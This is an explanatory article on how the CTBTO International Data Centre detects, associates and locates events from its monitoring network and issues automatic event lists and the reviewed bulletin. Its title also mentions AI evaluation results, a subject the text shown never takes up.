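# Automatic and analyst-reviewed event bulletins at the CTBTO International Data Centre, and staged release of AI evaluation results

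## What the International Data Centre does and who receives its lists

The International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna processes measurements from a worldwide network of stations that governments set up to detect nuclear explosions. It keeps a running catalogue of events, mostly earthquakes but also mining blasts, volcanic eruptions and, rarely, a nuclear test. Software compiles three successive lists within hours of an event. Analysts then review the third list and issue a corrected bulletin some days later. The centre belongs to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) and sends its lists to the States that have signed the treaty.

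### The treaty and provisional operation

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The vote was 158 to 3, with five abstentions, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR by three of its scientists, Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna. The treaty's first article, printed in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), bans each State from carrying out any nuclear explosion and requires it to stop anyone else from doing so in places it controls. The ban covers explosions of any size and for any purpose, including civil ones.

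Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. It becomes legally binding only when 44 named States, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors in the mid-1990s, have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023. Other States continue to ratify. Tonga became the 179th in July 2026, but it is not one of the 44, so its ratification did not bring entry into force any closer. The treaty has 188 signatories, according to Persico's *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle* (2026).

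In the meantime, a Preparatory Commission builds the monitoring system and runs it provisionally. Stations send data, software and analysts process it, and governments receive their lists, much as they would with the treaty in force. But the treaty's legal means of acting on the results are not yet available. States cannot request an on-site inspection under the treaty, and the Executive Council that would decide on such requests will not exist, until the last of the 44 States ratifies. North Korea exploded six nuclear devices between 2006 and 2017. Ringdal and colleagues write that the network detected all six and that signatory States received reports on them in special sessions of the Commission.

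### The stations

The network is called the International Monitoring System (IMS), and the treaty lists its facilities one by one. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, a chapter for practising seismologists written mostly by IDC staff, describe four types of station:

- **Seismic** stations (170) record the motion of the ground. They carry most of the load, because every nuclear explosion since 1980 has taken place underground.
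- **Hydroacoustic** stations (11) pick up sound in the oceans. Six use hydrophones, hung in a layer of water that carries sound over very long distances. The other five are cheaper and less effective: seismometers on steep-sided islands, where the sound turns into ground motion.
- **Infrasound** stations (60) measure tiny changes in air pressure at frequencies mostly too low for people to hear.
- **Radionuclide** stations (80) pump air through filters and measure the radioactive particles that stick. Half of them are also meant to measure radioactive xenon, a gas that escapes from an underground cavity more easily than particles do.

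With 16 laboratories that re-analyse radionuclide samples, the total comes to 337.

Only the radionuclide stations can prove that an explosion was nuclear. The other three types (seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound) record waves, which show when and where an event happened and how large it was. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, airborne particles and gas may take days or even weeks to reach a station. By then, analysts have long since finished with the wave data for the same event. The IDC therefore reports radionuclide findings separately and bases its event lists on wave data alone.

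The seismic network has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations. The primary stations send data to Vienna continuously, and 97% of it should arrive within five minutes of recording. Thirty of them are arrays, clusters of seismometers whose combined signals bring out weak waves and show the direction they came from. The auxiliary stations send data only on request. Coyne and colleagues explain that once the primary network has detected an event and software has worked out a rough location, the IDC requests data from every auxiliary station within 30 degrees of it (about 3,300 km), and from more distant stations that have a good chance of having recorded it. The additional readings make the location more precise but do not count towards admitting the event to a list. Because requests follow a detection by the primary network, an earthquake that only auxiliary stations recorded would never prompt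 one.

### From a signal to a bulletin

On 23 January 1995, a small earthquake of about magnitude 4 struck the Tibetan Plateau at 08:03:35. Roughly ten minutes later, its fastest waves reached NORSAR's large array in southern Norway and produced a pulse in the recording. Such a pulse is called an **arrival**, which is a signal at one station with a time, an amplitude, a direction and a slowness. Slowness is the time the wave takes to cross each kilometre of the array, and it helps indicate how far the wave has travelled. The next step is to identify the **phase**, or type of wave. The first pulse from a distant earthquake is normally a P wave, which is a wave of compression. S waves shake the ground sideways and arrive minutes later because they travel more slowly, so mistaking an S wave for a P wave puts the earthquake in the wrong place.

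NORSAR's analysts located this event using only their own array. Their solution was ten seconds later than that of the PDE, an American bulletin that draws on many stations, and about 150 km away from it. This was a good result for the method. Mykkeltveit, Hokland and Baadshaug (1995), in *A comparison of the NORSAR array monthly bulletin*, warn that locations from a single array can be off by several hundred kilometres.

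A better location needs arrivals from other stations, and an analyst or software must then decide which arrivals came from the same source. Pulses recorded in Norway, Kazakhstan and Australia may all come from one shock in Tibet or from three unrelated shocks. Deciding this is called **association**, which CTBTO describes as a highly complex task. The result is an **event**, which is a time, place, depth and magnitude that together account for a group of arrivals. An event is a hypothesis, and software can list an earthquake that never happened by grouping unrelated arrivals. A **bulletin** is a published list of events with the measurements behind them. At the IDC, the word usually means a list that analysts have reviewed, while the automatic products are called event lists.

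The reviewed bulletin can also miss real events, so the absence of a small event from it is weak evidence that nothing happened. The Tibetan earthquake does not appear in the reviewed bulletin of the trial data centre operating in 1995. That centre listed an event only if at least three primary stations had recorded P waves from it, and presumably too few had recorded a shock this small. Mykkeltveit and colleagues found 207 events of this kind in eight months of NORSAR's records. They believed all 207 were real, based on their analysts' long experience with the array, though the PDE confirmed only 11. Most were too small for the trial network to detect reliably, since its threshold was magnitude 4 or above in the regions where the events clustered.

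### The products

The IDC turns out its wave-based products in a fixed order.

| Product | Who or what makes it | From what |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Event List 1 (SEL1) | Software | Data from primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations |
| Standard Event List 2 (SEL2) | Software | The same, plus infrasound and the auxiliary seismic data requested after SEL1 |
| Standard Event List 3 (SEL3) | Software | The same, plus data that arrived late |
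| Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) | Analysts | SEL3, which they check, correct and add to |
| Standard Screened Event Bulletin (SSEB) | Software | The REB, without the events that screening tests attribute to natural or other non-nuclear causes |

The analysts also keep a wider working list, the Late Event Bulletin (LEB), which holds events with too few good recordings for the REB.

For the last product in the table, software runs each event through a set of tests after the analysts have finished. Coyne and colleagues judge the most effective test to be a comparison of two magnitudes, one measured on waves that pass through the body of the Earth and one on waves that run along its surface. An explosion produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude. Other tests use the event's depth, since nobody can place a bomb tens of kilometres down, and whether it was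 offshore.

Most of the events that remain after screening are not suspicious. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, who work at the IDC, compiled figures from 25 years of bulletins. The tests screen out 32% of REB events. Another 35% are too small for the tests (below magnitude 3.5), 19% lack sufficient data, and 14% are tested but not screened out. The screened bulletin contains all but the first group, about two-thirds of the REB, and roughly four in five of its entries are there because the tests could not be applied to them. Even the 14% that were tested only failed to look clearly natural, which does not mean they looked like nuclear explosions.

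### Who judges

The IDC does not declare at any step in this sequence that an event was a nuclear test. The treaty's Protocol, as published by CTBTO, provides that the centre's products do not prejudge the nature of any event and leaves the final judgement to the States. Ringdal and colleagues contrast this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose secretariat does make such assessments.

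Under the Protocol, a State may ask the IDC to apply that State's own screening criteria to the standard products, or to analyse data on a particular event to identify its source. The IDC does the calculation, but the output counts as a product of the State that asked for it.

The arrangement keeps the technical staff out of disputes they have no authority to settle. The Korea Times reports that President Donald Trump has accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny. In a case like that, the IDC can give every government the same recordings and leave the governments to argue over what the recordings mean.

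Each government needs people who can read the data. Many have set up a national data centre, often inside an earthquake institute or a radiation monitoring agency. Norway is well equipped. Its parliament decided in 1999 that the country should act as if the treaty were in force. NORSAR, its national data centre, keeps staff on duty around the clock and sends the foreign ministry more detailed assessments than the CTBTO's secretariat has a mandate to provide. Other governments lack the staff or equipment for such a centre. The CTBTO offers them training and a ready-made software package, which help but probably do not make up for everything they lack. A government with no seismologists of its own will in practice have to rely on the IDC's reviewed bulletin or on an ally's reading of the data.

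### Who receives the lists

The lists go to signatory States. Each has a secure account with the CTBTO, through which the users it has named can download everything from the raw recordings to the finished bulletins. The treaty requires equal and timely access for all States, and the standard products cost them nothing beyond their ordinary contributions.

The treaty gives these rights to States Parties, meaning States that the treaty binds, and there are none yet. During provisional operation, signing the treaty is enough. The United States, China and Russia therefore get the same lists at the same time as Tonga, although none of those three has a ratification in place. India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only States to have openly conducted nuclear tests since 1996, have not signed and have no such access.

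The only recipient of the REB outside this group is the International Seismological Centre in Britain, which merges bulletins from agencies around the world into a common record of earthquakes for scientific use.

### Where the design came from

The review stage is older than the treaty. From 1976 a Group of Scientific Experts met regularly in Geneva, under the Conference on Disarmament, to work out how countries could monitor a test ban with shared seismic data. Ringdal and colleagues, who worked on test-ban monitoring at NORSAR and included the group's scientific secretary, count three worldwide trials, in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995 to 2000. The last, GSETT-3, had a prototype data centre and a network already divided into primary and auxiliary stations. The diplomats who negotiated the treaty between 1994 and 1996 drew heavily on the group's work. A comparison by Mykkeltveit and colleagues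 shows that the prototype was issuing a Reviewed Event Bulletin, under that name, by January 1995. It covers only the reviewed bulletin, so it doesn't show whether several grades of automatic list already came before it. Screening followed soon after. *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC* describes a trial of the screening tests on the bulletins of 1996 and 1997, which held more than 30,000 events above magnitude 3.5, including two underground nuclear tests at Lop Nor, in China.

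## Making the three automatic lists

Two stages of computing produce all three Standard Event Lists. In station processing, software picks out arrivals in the recordings of one station at a time. In network processing, another program uses the arrivals from all the stations to work out which events could have produced them. Station processing runs continuously, while network processing runs three times over every stretch of data and produces a list each time. The repeated runs are needed because some recordings relevant to an event reach Vienna hours after the first waves.

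Network processing uses the measured arrivals and does not recheck the recordings behind them. A mistake in station processing therefore tends to end up in the list, unless the faulty arrival fits no event and drops out.

### Finding a signal at one station

Software cuts the incoming data into fixed blocks of 10 minutes for primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations and 30 minutes for infrasound. According to Coyne and colleagues, work on a block begins once 95% of its data has arrived.

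The software first runs quality control on the data. Faults in instruments and links show up as a single wild value, a run of zeros, the same value repeated over four to ten samples, or a gap. The software repairs some of these by interpolation and masks the rest, so that later steps skip those samples. If more than about a third of a channel needs masking, the software usually drops that channel for the whole block.

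The next step is to filter the recordings, keeping only a narrow band of frequencies. The ground is always moving, and much of its motion is slower or faster than the waves of interest, so filtering can bring out a signal that is hard to see in the raw trace. Coyne and colleagues show this with a recording made at San Ignacio in Bolivia on 9 October 2006. When they filter it to between 1 and 2 cycles per second (hertz), a clear pulse appears at 01:55:39. The time fits North Korea's first nuclear test. *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics*, by Graham and Le Bras, gives the test's origin time as 01:35:28, so the wave took about twenty minutes to travel through the Earth.

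Arrays allow a further step called beamforming. A wave reaches an array's sensors at different times. If it crosses the ground at 15 km/s, it takes 0.2 seconds to reach a sensor 3 km further along its path. The software shifts each sensor's trace by the matching delay and adds the traces together. This strengthens the signal, while the noise, which differs from sensor to sensor, partly cancels. In theory, the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of sensors (Kitov 2026, *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake*), so nine sensors triple it. The right delays depend on where the wave came from, which is not yet known, so the IDC forms many beams for each array, each aimed at one direction and slowness and filtered to one frequency band.

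On every beam the software then compares two running averages of the signal's strength. The short-term average (STA) typically covers one second and the long-term average (LTA) 60 seconds. Their ratio serves as the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

SNR = STA / LTA

The STA is a plain moving average. The LTA is recursive, which means that each new value blends a small share of the short-term average into the previous value:

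new LTA = (1 − 1/L) × old LTA + (1/L) × STA

Here L is the number of samples in the long window. At 40 samples a second, L is 2,400, so one sample hardly changes the LTA. The LTA also lags the STA by half a second, which helps keep a new signal out of the noise level it is compared with.

The software registers a possible detection when the ratio passes a threshold, which varies with the frequency band. Coyne and colleagues give example settings for a three-component station, a single site that records vertical, north–south and east–west motion. The threshold for vertical motion is 3.5 in the lowest bands, around 1 hertz, and rises to 6 in the band from 4 to 8 hertz. Several beams often pass at nearly the same moment, and the software keeps the one with the highest ratio. In an example from the German array GERES, three beams had ratios of 4.4, 7.5 and 3.0 against thresholds of 3.4, 3.5 and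 4.0. The first two passed, and the software kept the one at 7.5.

Noise often passes this test. Any short burst that raises the one-second average to three and a half times the background counts as a detection, whether it came from an earthquake or from something a few hundred metres from the instrument. A higher threshold would remove many of these false detections, but it would also remove weak real signals. Because the centre must not miss a small explosion, it is better to let noise through and remove it later.

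The detector also misses real signals, most often when seismic activity is highest. If the background averages 10 units, a wave has to raise the one-second average to 35 to be detected. If a large earthquake has just raised the background to 100 units, the next wave has to raise the one-second average to 350, so the detector misses a small shock that it would have registered easily an hour before. Kitov describes this for the magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka in July 2025, when noise from the main shock hid aftershocks in the first minutes.

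Kitov works on a different detector, which slides the recording of a past event along the new data and measures how closely the two match. He estimates that it can find signals ten times smaller. But the method needs an earlier event from the same area as a template. It is therefore useful for monitoring a known test site but can't replace a general detector, which has to catch a first explosion in a place with no earlier recorded events.

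Infrasound stations use their own detector, which relies more on how closely the pressure traces from neighbouring sensors match than on how far the amplitude has risen.

### Timing, measuring and naming the arrival

The time at which the ratio passes the threshold is only a rough arrival time, because the averages take a moment to respond. The software refines this estimate with the Akaike information criterion, a statistic for choosing between models of the same data. It tries each instant near the trigger as the boundary between noise and signal and keeps the one that splits the trace best. The correction is at most two seconds.

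Even then, the IDC gives an automatic arrival time an uncertainty of 0.7 to 1.7 seconds, compared with 0.1 to 1.1 seconds for a time set by an analyst. This difference affects location because a P wave from a distant earthquake moves across the ground at 11 km/s or more, so an error of one second at one station corresponds to at least 11 km.

At an array, the software uses a finer search to estimate the wave's direction and slowness. It computes the power of the combined sensor signals for a range of directions and slownesses, and takes the combination with the most power. It then steers a new beam to that direction and slowness and measures the onset and amplitude again. A three-component station has only one site, so the software uses the shape of the ground motion instead. A P wave moves the ground back and forth along its path, so the line of motion points back towards the source. The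 errors are much larger than at an array.

The IDC measures the amplitude in a window that ends 5.5 seconds after the onset. Kitov says the window is short because the IDC's purpose is to detect explosions, which peak almost at once. A great earthquake keeps growing for much longer, so the window ends before the peak. For the Sumatra earthquake of December 2004, the IDC's body-wave magnitude was 5.7, while the American earthquake centre NEIC calculated 7.2 on the same type of scale. Coyne and colleagues say that the gap is negligible below magnitude 4 and reaches almost half a unit between 5 and 6. The IDC's figure is therefore unreliable for major earthquakes but sound for small events, the range in which a hidden test would fall.

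Next the software gives the arrival a provisional type. At an array it relies on apparent velocity, which is the inverse of slowness. A wave from far away comes up steeply from below and crosses the array almost at once, so it seems very fast. A wave from nearby travels more nearly along the surface. Coyne and colleagues give these ranges, which vary somewhat from station to station:

| Apparent velocity | Provisional type |
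|---|---|
| 11 km/s or more | P wave from more than 20 degrees away (about 2,200 km) |
| 5.7 to 11 km/s | P wave from nearer |
| 2.9 to 5.7 km/s | S wave from nearer |
| 2.9 km/s or less | Noise |

The stage in the last row removes many of the false detections. According to Kitov, the software relabels detections with implausible measurements as noise phases and keeps them out of association.

Arrivals at three-component stations are harder to classify. The default rules use how straight the ground motion is, how the horizontal motion compares with the vertical, and the main frequency. They label an arrival with clean, mostly vertical motion as a P wave and everything else as an S wave, so a messy burst of noise is labelled S unless one of the IDC's separate noise tests identifies it. As an alternative to the rules, the IDC has three small neural networks, which separate noise from signal,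 then distant waves from near ones, then P from S. They also use the number of other arrivals the station recorded around the same time.

Wrong names are common, and they do more harm than a slightly wrong time. If a source is 450 km from a station and S waves travel at 4.5 km/s, the S wave arrives after 100 seconds. If the software calls it a P wave, which travels at 8 km/s, it will calculate a distance of 800 km. Graham and Le Bras found that analysts rename about a third of the arrivals in reviewed events. Not all of these changes correct mistakes, because station processing has only the name P and a catch-all label for waves from a distant source, while analysts distinguish a dozen or so types.

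One of those types is pP, a wave that goes up from the source, bounces off the surface above it and reaches the station after the P wave. The delay between the two depends on how deep the source is. If the software does not recognise pP, its depth estimate may be badly wrong.

Finally, the software groups the arrivals at each station that appear to come from the same source. If a group includes both a P and an S wave, the time between their arrivals gives the distance to the source and the measured direction gives the bearing, so data from that station alone are enough for a rough location.

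### Joining arrivals into events

The IDC has long used a program called Global Association to associate arrivals with events. The program divides the Earth into a grid of cells, treats each cell as a possible source, and looks for arrivals that would fit a source there. Starting from the arrivals and working back to their sources would mean trying an enormous number of combinations.

For example, the P wave from the small Tibetan earthquake of January 1995 took about ten minutes to reach NORSAR's array in Norway. For the grid cell under that part of Tibet, the program subtracts ten minutes from the arrival time in Norway to get a possible origin time. It then predicts when P waves should reach stations in Kazakhstan, Australia and elsewhere, and collects the arrivals that come close to those times and have about the right direction and slowness. If there are enough of them, it has a candidate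 event. If the arrival in Norway came from Japan instead, few arrivals at other stations will match the predictions for the Tibetan cell.

A real earthquake produces good matches in several neighbouring cells, and an arrival can fit more than one candidate. The program resolves these overlaps and assigns each arrival to one event. It then discards candidates whose measurements have a total weight below a minimum, which is lower for the automatic lists than for the REB.

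Most of the serious errors in the lists come from this stage. CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* names two of them. A **mixed event** combines arrivals from two real shocks. A **split event** is one real shock that appears as two. Splitting happens most easily with large earthquakes, because they send so many kinds of wave to so many stations that the leftover arrivals can fit a second source.

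The program can also form an event that never happened. NORSAR's *Application of detection probabilities in the IDC global phase association process* (2011) examines an SEL3 event in north-west Africa that was based on detections at four stations. The arrival times agreed well enough to meet Global Association's criteria. NORSAR's scientists had used years of bulletins to work out how large an event in a given region must be for a given station to have an even chance of detecting it. For example, an event in one part of western China must be magnitude 3.8 for their ARCES array in northern Norway to have that chance. They used such figures to calculate how likely each station was to detect the supposed African event. For three of the four detecting stations, the probability was close to zero. The station at Torodi in Niger had a probability of 0.98, yet no arrival there was associated with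 the event. Twenty-two stations were more likely to detect the event than the third most likely of the four that supposedly had.

Those numbers make the event very hard to believe, and the analysts had rejected it. NORSAR calls the case typical of false entries in SEL3, but says that most entries are real and that many have remarkably accurate sets of arrivals. A few unrelated arrivals can line up in time by chance, and a program that tests mainly for agreement in time, direction and slowness has few ways to recognize the error. The lack of detections at other stations is good evidence against such events, and NORSAR's project tried to use it.

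Aftershocks are hard for a different reason. Shocks from the same fault, minutes or seconds apart, send nearly identical waves to the same stations, so the program has little evidence for deciding which pulse in Norway belongs with which in Australia. Kitov writes that after the Sumatra earthquake of 2004 the number of SEL3 events and arrivals made interactive analysis impossible. This can only be true of the normal routine, since the IDC eventually published reviewed aftershocks from that sequence. Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, count 1.27 million SEL3 events between June 1999 and May 2023, or about 145 a day. They omitted the months after the 2011 earthquake off Japan from their monthly chart to keep the rest readable.

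### Calculating the location

A grid cell gives only an approximate place. To refine it, the software looks for the latitude, longitude, depth and origin time that best account for all the measurements together. It does so by least squares, which means making this sum as small as possible:

misfit = Σ [(observed − predicted) / σ]²

The sum covers every arrival time, direction and slowness in use. The predicted value is what the station should have recorded for an event at the trial location, and σ is the uncertainty. Dividing by σ gives a precise arrival time at a good array more weight than an imprecise direction from a single site.

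Travel time does not increase in simple proportion to distance, so no formula gives the location directly. The software starts from the rough location, calculates which shift would reduce the misfit, moves there and repeats. Coyne and colleagues describe safeguards that limit early steps to 3,000 km and later ones to 1,500 km. If the steps grow twice in a row and the result is clearly getting worse, the calculation stops with an error message. Otherwise it continues until the result settles or it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

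The predicted times come from standard tables that treat the Earth as a set of uniform shells, with corrections for its flattened shape, the height of the station and, in some regions, known differences in the rock. Where the corrections are poor, the predicted times for a region can all be too early or all too late, and measuring the arrivals more carefully will not help. The problem is greatest for small events, because they have few arrivals and their locations have to rely on directions and slownesses, which have their own biases. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a project to validate a possible new locator, LocOO3D, which can use a three-dimensional model of wave speeds.

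### The program that makes the lists today

Global Association has a designated successor, NET-VISA, but the published sources do not make entirely clear which of the two is running now. NET-VISA looks for the set of events that most probably explains all the detections. Analysts have used it since 2018 to find events that SEL3 missed.

The clearest account is in CTBTO's annual report, published in June 2026. Working Group B, the body in which governments' experts oversee verification, considered a plan at its 65th session to replace the event-forming algorithm then in operation with the latest version of NET-VISA. It agreed that analysts should start from the NET-VISA bulletin and that authorised users should be able to obtain it. The session was under way in early September 2025 (NORSAR, 2025). The annual report calls the decision an approval and does not describe a completed changeover.

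Two other recent texts are relevant but do not settle the question. Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues (2025), in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, write that NET-VISA events "are added to Standard Event Lists", which seems to mean that they supplement the existing lists rather than replace them. Kitov (2026) still describes Global Association as the source of SEL3, but he bases his account of the processing on the 2012 chapter by Coyne and colleagues, so he may be describing the system as it was then.

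Global Association was probably still making the three lists in September 2025, and NET-VISA has probably been approved to take over the role of SEL3. Whether it has done so by now is uncertain. The decision as reported covers only the list from which analysts start. It does not settle what will produce SEL1 and SEL2, which matter because they trigger the requests for auxiliary data.

The change should help most with false events of the African kind. NET-VISA estimates how likely each station is to detect a given event, so it treats a candidate event as less likely if a nearby station did not detect it. These estimates are its **priors**, statistics of past behaviour that the program applies to new data. The approved version draws them from a long period; Shashkin and colleagues mention five to ten years. They expect this to make the results more consistent over time. A possible drawback,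 which they do not discuss, is that the program will for a while treat a station that has recently changed as if it still behaved in the old way.

### Why the processing runs three times

**SEL1** uses only the primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations. P waves take about twenty minutes to reach the far side of the Earth, a block takes up to ten minutes to fill, and transmission takes up to five. That leaves about 25 minutes of the first hour for computing, so SEL1 is probably about as early as a worldwide list of this kind can be.

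Its main use inside the IDC is to determine which auxiliary data the software requests. The software e-mails a request giving the station, the channels, and the start and end times. The recording comes back by e-mail, encoded as text. The method is old-fashioned but easy for very different institutions to support.

The software requests auxiliary data for events listed in SEL1, so the usefulness of the data depends on the accuracy of the SEL1 entry. If the event is false, the noise that comes back may contain a chance arrival or two that seem to confirm it. The software requests no data at this stage for an event that SEL1 missed, but if the event appears in SEL2, it can still request data in time for the third run.

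Some requests to auxiliary stations go unanswered. CTBTO reports that 110 of the 120 auxiliary stations were certified at the end of 2025. Two stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan resumed operating that year. Host countries must pay to run the stations, which CTBTO describes as a significant challenge for developing countries whose stations do not belong to a larger network. The improvement from SEL1 to SEL2 will therefore be smaller in some regions than in others.

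**SEL2** adds the auxiliary data and infrasound. Sound in the air is much slower than seismic waves. The IDC assumes about 0.3 km/s, so an explosion's sound covers only some 1,100 km in an hour, and few infrasound stations are likely to be that close. In four hours it can travel about 4,300 km, enough to reach several stations. The IDC's travel-time model extends to 60 degrees, about 6,700 km. Sound from that far away takes slightly more than six hours to arrive and would just miss even the third list.

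Sound travels through the sea at around 1.5 km/s, which falls in between. Graham and Le Bras describe explosions of Lateiki, a submarine volcano in the Pacific, that two hydroacoustic stations recorded in November 2019 at distances of 84 and 143 degrees. The sound would have taken an hour and three-quarters to reach the nearer station and about three hours to reach the farther one. So although SEL1 formally includes hydroacoustic data, it may come out before a signal crossing an ocean has reached the stations.

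**SEL3** includes data that arrived late. When a station reconnects after losing its link, the transmission rules require it to send the newest data first and then fill in the gap, working backwards. This keeps recent data up to date but further delays the missing hours. The network that carries the data was available 96.6% of the time in 2025, against a target of 99.5%. CTBTO attributes the shortfall largely to long power cuts and maintenance at certain stations. Excluding those stations, availability was 99.6%. SEL3 therefore probably has little late data to add for most events, but it could considerably change the location of an event near a station that was offline.

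### When each list comes out

CTBTO's sources give different hours for the lists. The earliest figures are in *Data Processing at the International Data Centre*, a CTBTO news item from April 2008.

| Source | Date | SEL1 | SEL2 | SEL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTBTO, news item | April 2008 | 2 h | 6 h | 12 h |
| Coyne and colleagues | January 2012 | 1 h | 3 h | 6 h |
| Graham and Le Bras, poster | 2021 | 1.5 h | 4 h | 6 h |
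| Qorbani and colleagues, poster | 2023 | 1 h | 4 h | 6 h |
| CTBTO, website | Current | 1 h | 4 h | 6 h |

The figures to use today are 1, 4 and 6 hours. The website and the latest poster agree on them.

The drop in SEL3's delay from 12 hours to 6 between 2008 and 2012 looks like a real change. All three lists became faster, SEL1 and SEL3 by exactly half, and every later source gives six hours for SEL3. The smaller differences are more likely loose description. Only the 2012 chapter gives three hours for SEL2, in a caption, and only the 2021 poster gives an hour and a half for SEL1, although IDC staff had written one hour the year before. The schedule may still have shifted briefly in between, since none of these sources explains its figures.

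CTBTO counts the hours from when the data are recorded, not from the event, so the waves' travel time from a distant source adds to the wait. After a suspected test at noon, a government can expect a first automatic location soon after one o'clock, a better one soon after four, and the version that analysts will review by a little after six.

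## Deciding which events enter each list

A candidate event enters a list only if enough good measurements support it. Under the **event definition criteria**, the IDC gives each measurement a fixed weight, adds up the weights and compares the sum with a minimum. Coyne and colleagues give the minimum as 3.55 for SEL1, SEL2 and SEL3, and 4.6 for the REB. To enter the REB, an event also needs measurements from at least three primary stations, which for this rule include hydroacoustic and infrasound stations as well as the 50 primary seismic stations.

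### The weights

A measurement counts only if it is used to calculate the event's location. Seismologists call these measurements **defining**. One arrival can supply up to three of them: its time, direction and slowness.

| Arrival | Station | Time | Direction | Slowness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First P wave | Primary seismic array | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Any later wave | Primary seismic array | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
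| First P wave | Primary three-component station | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Any later wave | Primary three-component station | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Sound in water | Hydroacoustic station | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Sound in air | Infrasound station | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Any | Auxiliary seismic station | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights roughly follow how much each measurement helps to locate an event. At seismic stations, time is usually the most useful measurement, and direction and slowness are much less useful from a single site than from an array. For infrasound, direction instead has more weight than time, probably because the speed of sound through the air is hard to predict and the IDC assigns a large error to its predicted times. Slowness has no weight at hydroacoustic stations because the IDC treats it as a constant there.

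Analysts normally stop using direction and slowness from seismic stations once they have more than six arrival times from primary stations, because the poorer measurements can then make the location worse. An event can't lose its place in the REB as a result, because seven arrival times count for at least 4.9, which is enough for inclusion, even if they all belong to later waves.

Auxiliary stations add nothing to an event's weight, however many of them recorded it. This also prevents a false event from gaining weight through chance arrivals in the auxiliary data that the IDC requested because of it.

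### Some worked sums

These examples assume that the location uses every measurement the table allows. Unless stated otherwise, each station recorded only the first P wave.

| Recordings | Sum | Automatic lists | REB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One array, one three-component station | 1.8 + 1.4 = 3.2 | No | No |
| Two arrays | 1.8 + 1.8 = 3.6 | Yes | No |
| Three three-component stations | 1.4 + 1.4 + 1.4 = 4.2 | Yes | No |
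| One array with a first and a later wave, one three-component station | 1.8 + 1.5 + 1.4 = 4.7 | Yes | No |
| Two arrays, one three-component station | 1.8 + 1.8 + 1.4 = 5.0 | Yes | Yes |

An event detected by two arrays only just qualifies for the automatic lists. If the software leaves out one direction measurement because it fits badly, the sum drops to 3.2, which is too low for the event to be included.

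Three three-component stations meet the REB's required station count but not its required weight. If one of them also recorded an S wave, the total weight would rise to 4.9 and the event would qualify. Replacing one of the three with an array gives exactly 4.6, which is enough under the rule as Coyne and colleagues state it. A poster by Graham and Le Bras gives the threshold as "≥ 4.6" in one place and "> 4.6" in another, and an event with a weight of exactly 4.6 would qualify only under the first.

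The example with a sum of 4.7 has enough weight but only two stations, so it stays out of the REB. Coyne and colleagues write that a weight of 4.6 "essentially" means three primary stations. This is true when each station contributes one arrival, since two such stations can reach at most 3.6. But later waves add weight too, and by the table, even a single array that recorded a P wave and two later waves would reach 4.8. Graham and Le Bras list the three stations as a separate condition for the REB, which excludes such events.

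An event that misses an early list can still qualify for a later one. Suppose that one array and one three-component station record a blast, for a sum of 3.2. The blast can't enter SEL1. If an infrasound station picks up its sound two hours later, the sum rises to 5.0 with three primary stations, so the blast can enter SEL2 and eventually the REB. Auxiliary seismic data, the other addition to SEL2, can't make an event qualify directly, but they could help indirectly if a better location showed that a leftover arrival at another primary station belonged to the event.

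### Why the minimum rises

An event has four unknowns: latitude, longitude, depth and time. Two arrays supply six measurements, which leaves only two to check the solution. Those checks are weak because four of the six measurements are directions and slownesses, so unrelated arrivals at two arrays will sometimes agree well enough by chance. Adding a three-component station brings the total to nine measurements and leaves five for checking. A false event would then also need a third unrelated arrival at the right time.

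The IDC accepts the weaker evidence at first because a false entry is easier to correct than a missed event. A false entry in SEL1 wastes some requests for auxiliary data and some of an analyst's time. If a real event is still missing from SEL3, an analyst has to find it without an automatic entry to start from. A low minimum therefore suits lists that are used for further work. The drawback is that about half of the SEL3 entries never reach the REB.

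Once the REB comes out, governments may act on an entry, and the International Seismological Centre copies it into a permanent record, so a false event is harder to take back. But detections at three stations don't guarantee that an event is real. The false event in north-west Africa had detections at four. The sum doesn't account for stations that should have detected an event and didn't, so analysts have to notice those missing detections themselves.

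The rule also doesn't guarantee that every qualifying event enters the REB. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, recalls trials in which IDC analysts reviewed a list made by matching new signals to recordings of past events. They confirmed many events that met the criteria but were missing from the REB. He puts these extra events at 50% to 70%, but it's not clear whether that is a share of the events reviewed or an increase over the REB. The software and the analysts had missed them in routine work, so an event missing from the REB may have been too weak for the rule or may have gone unnoticed.

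### The analysts' wider list

The LEB has no minimum weight. According to Graham and Le Bras, an event qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

- defining arrivals at three or more stations that are not at the same site
- defining acoustic arrivals at two or more infrasound stations
- defining acoustic arrivals at two or more hydroacoustic stations
- an analyst considers the event to be of particular interest.

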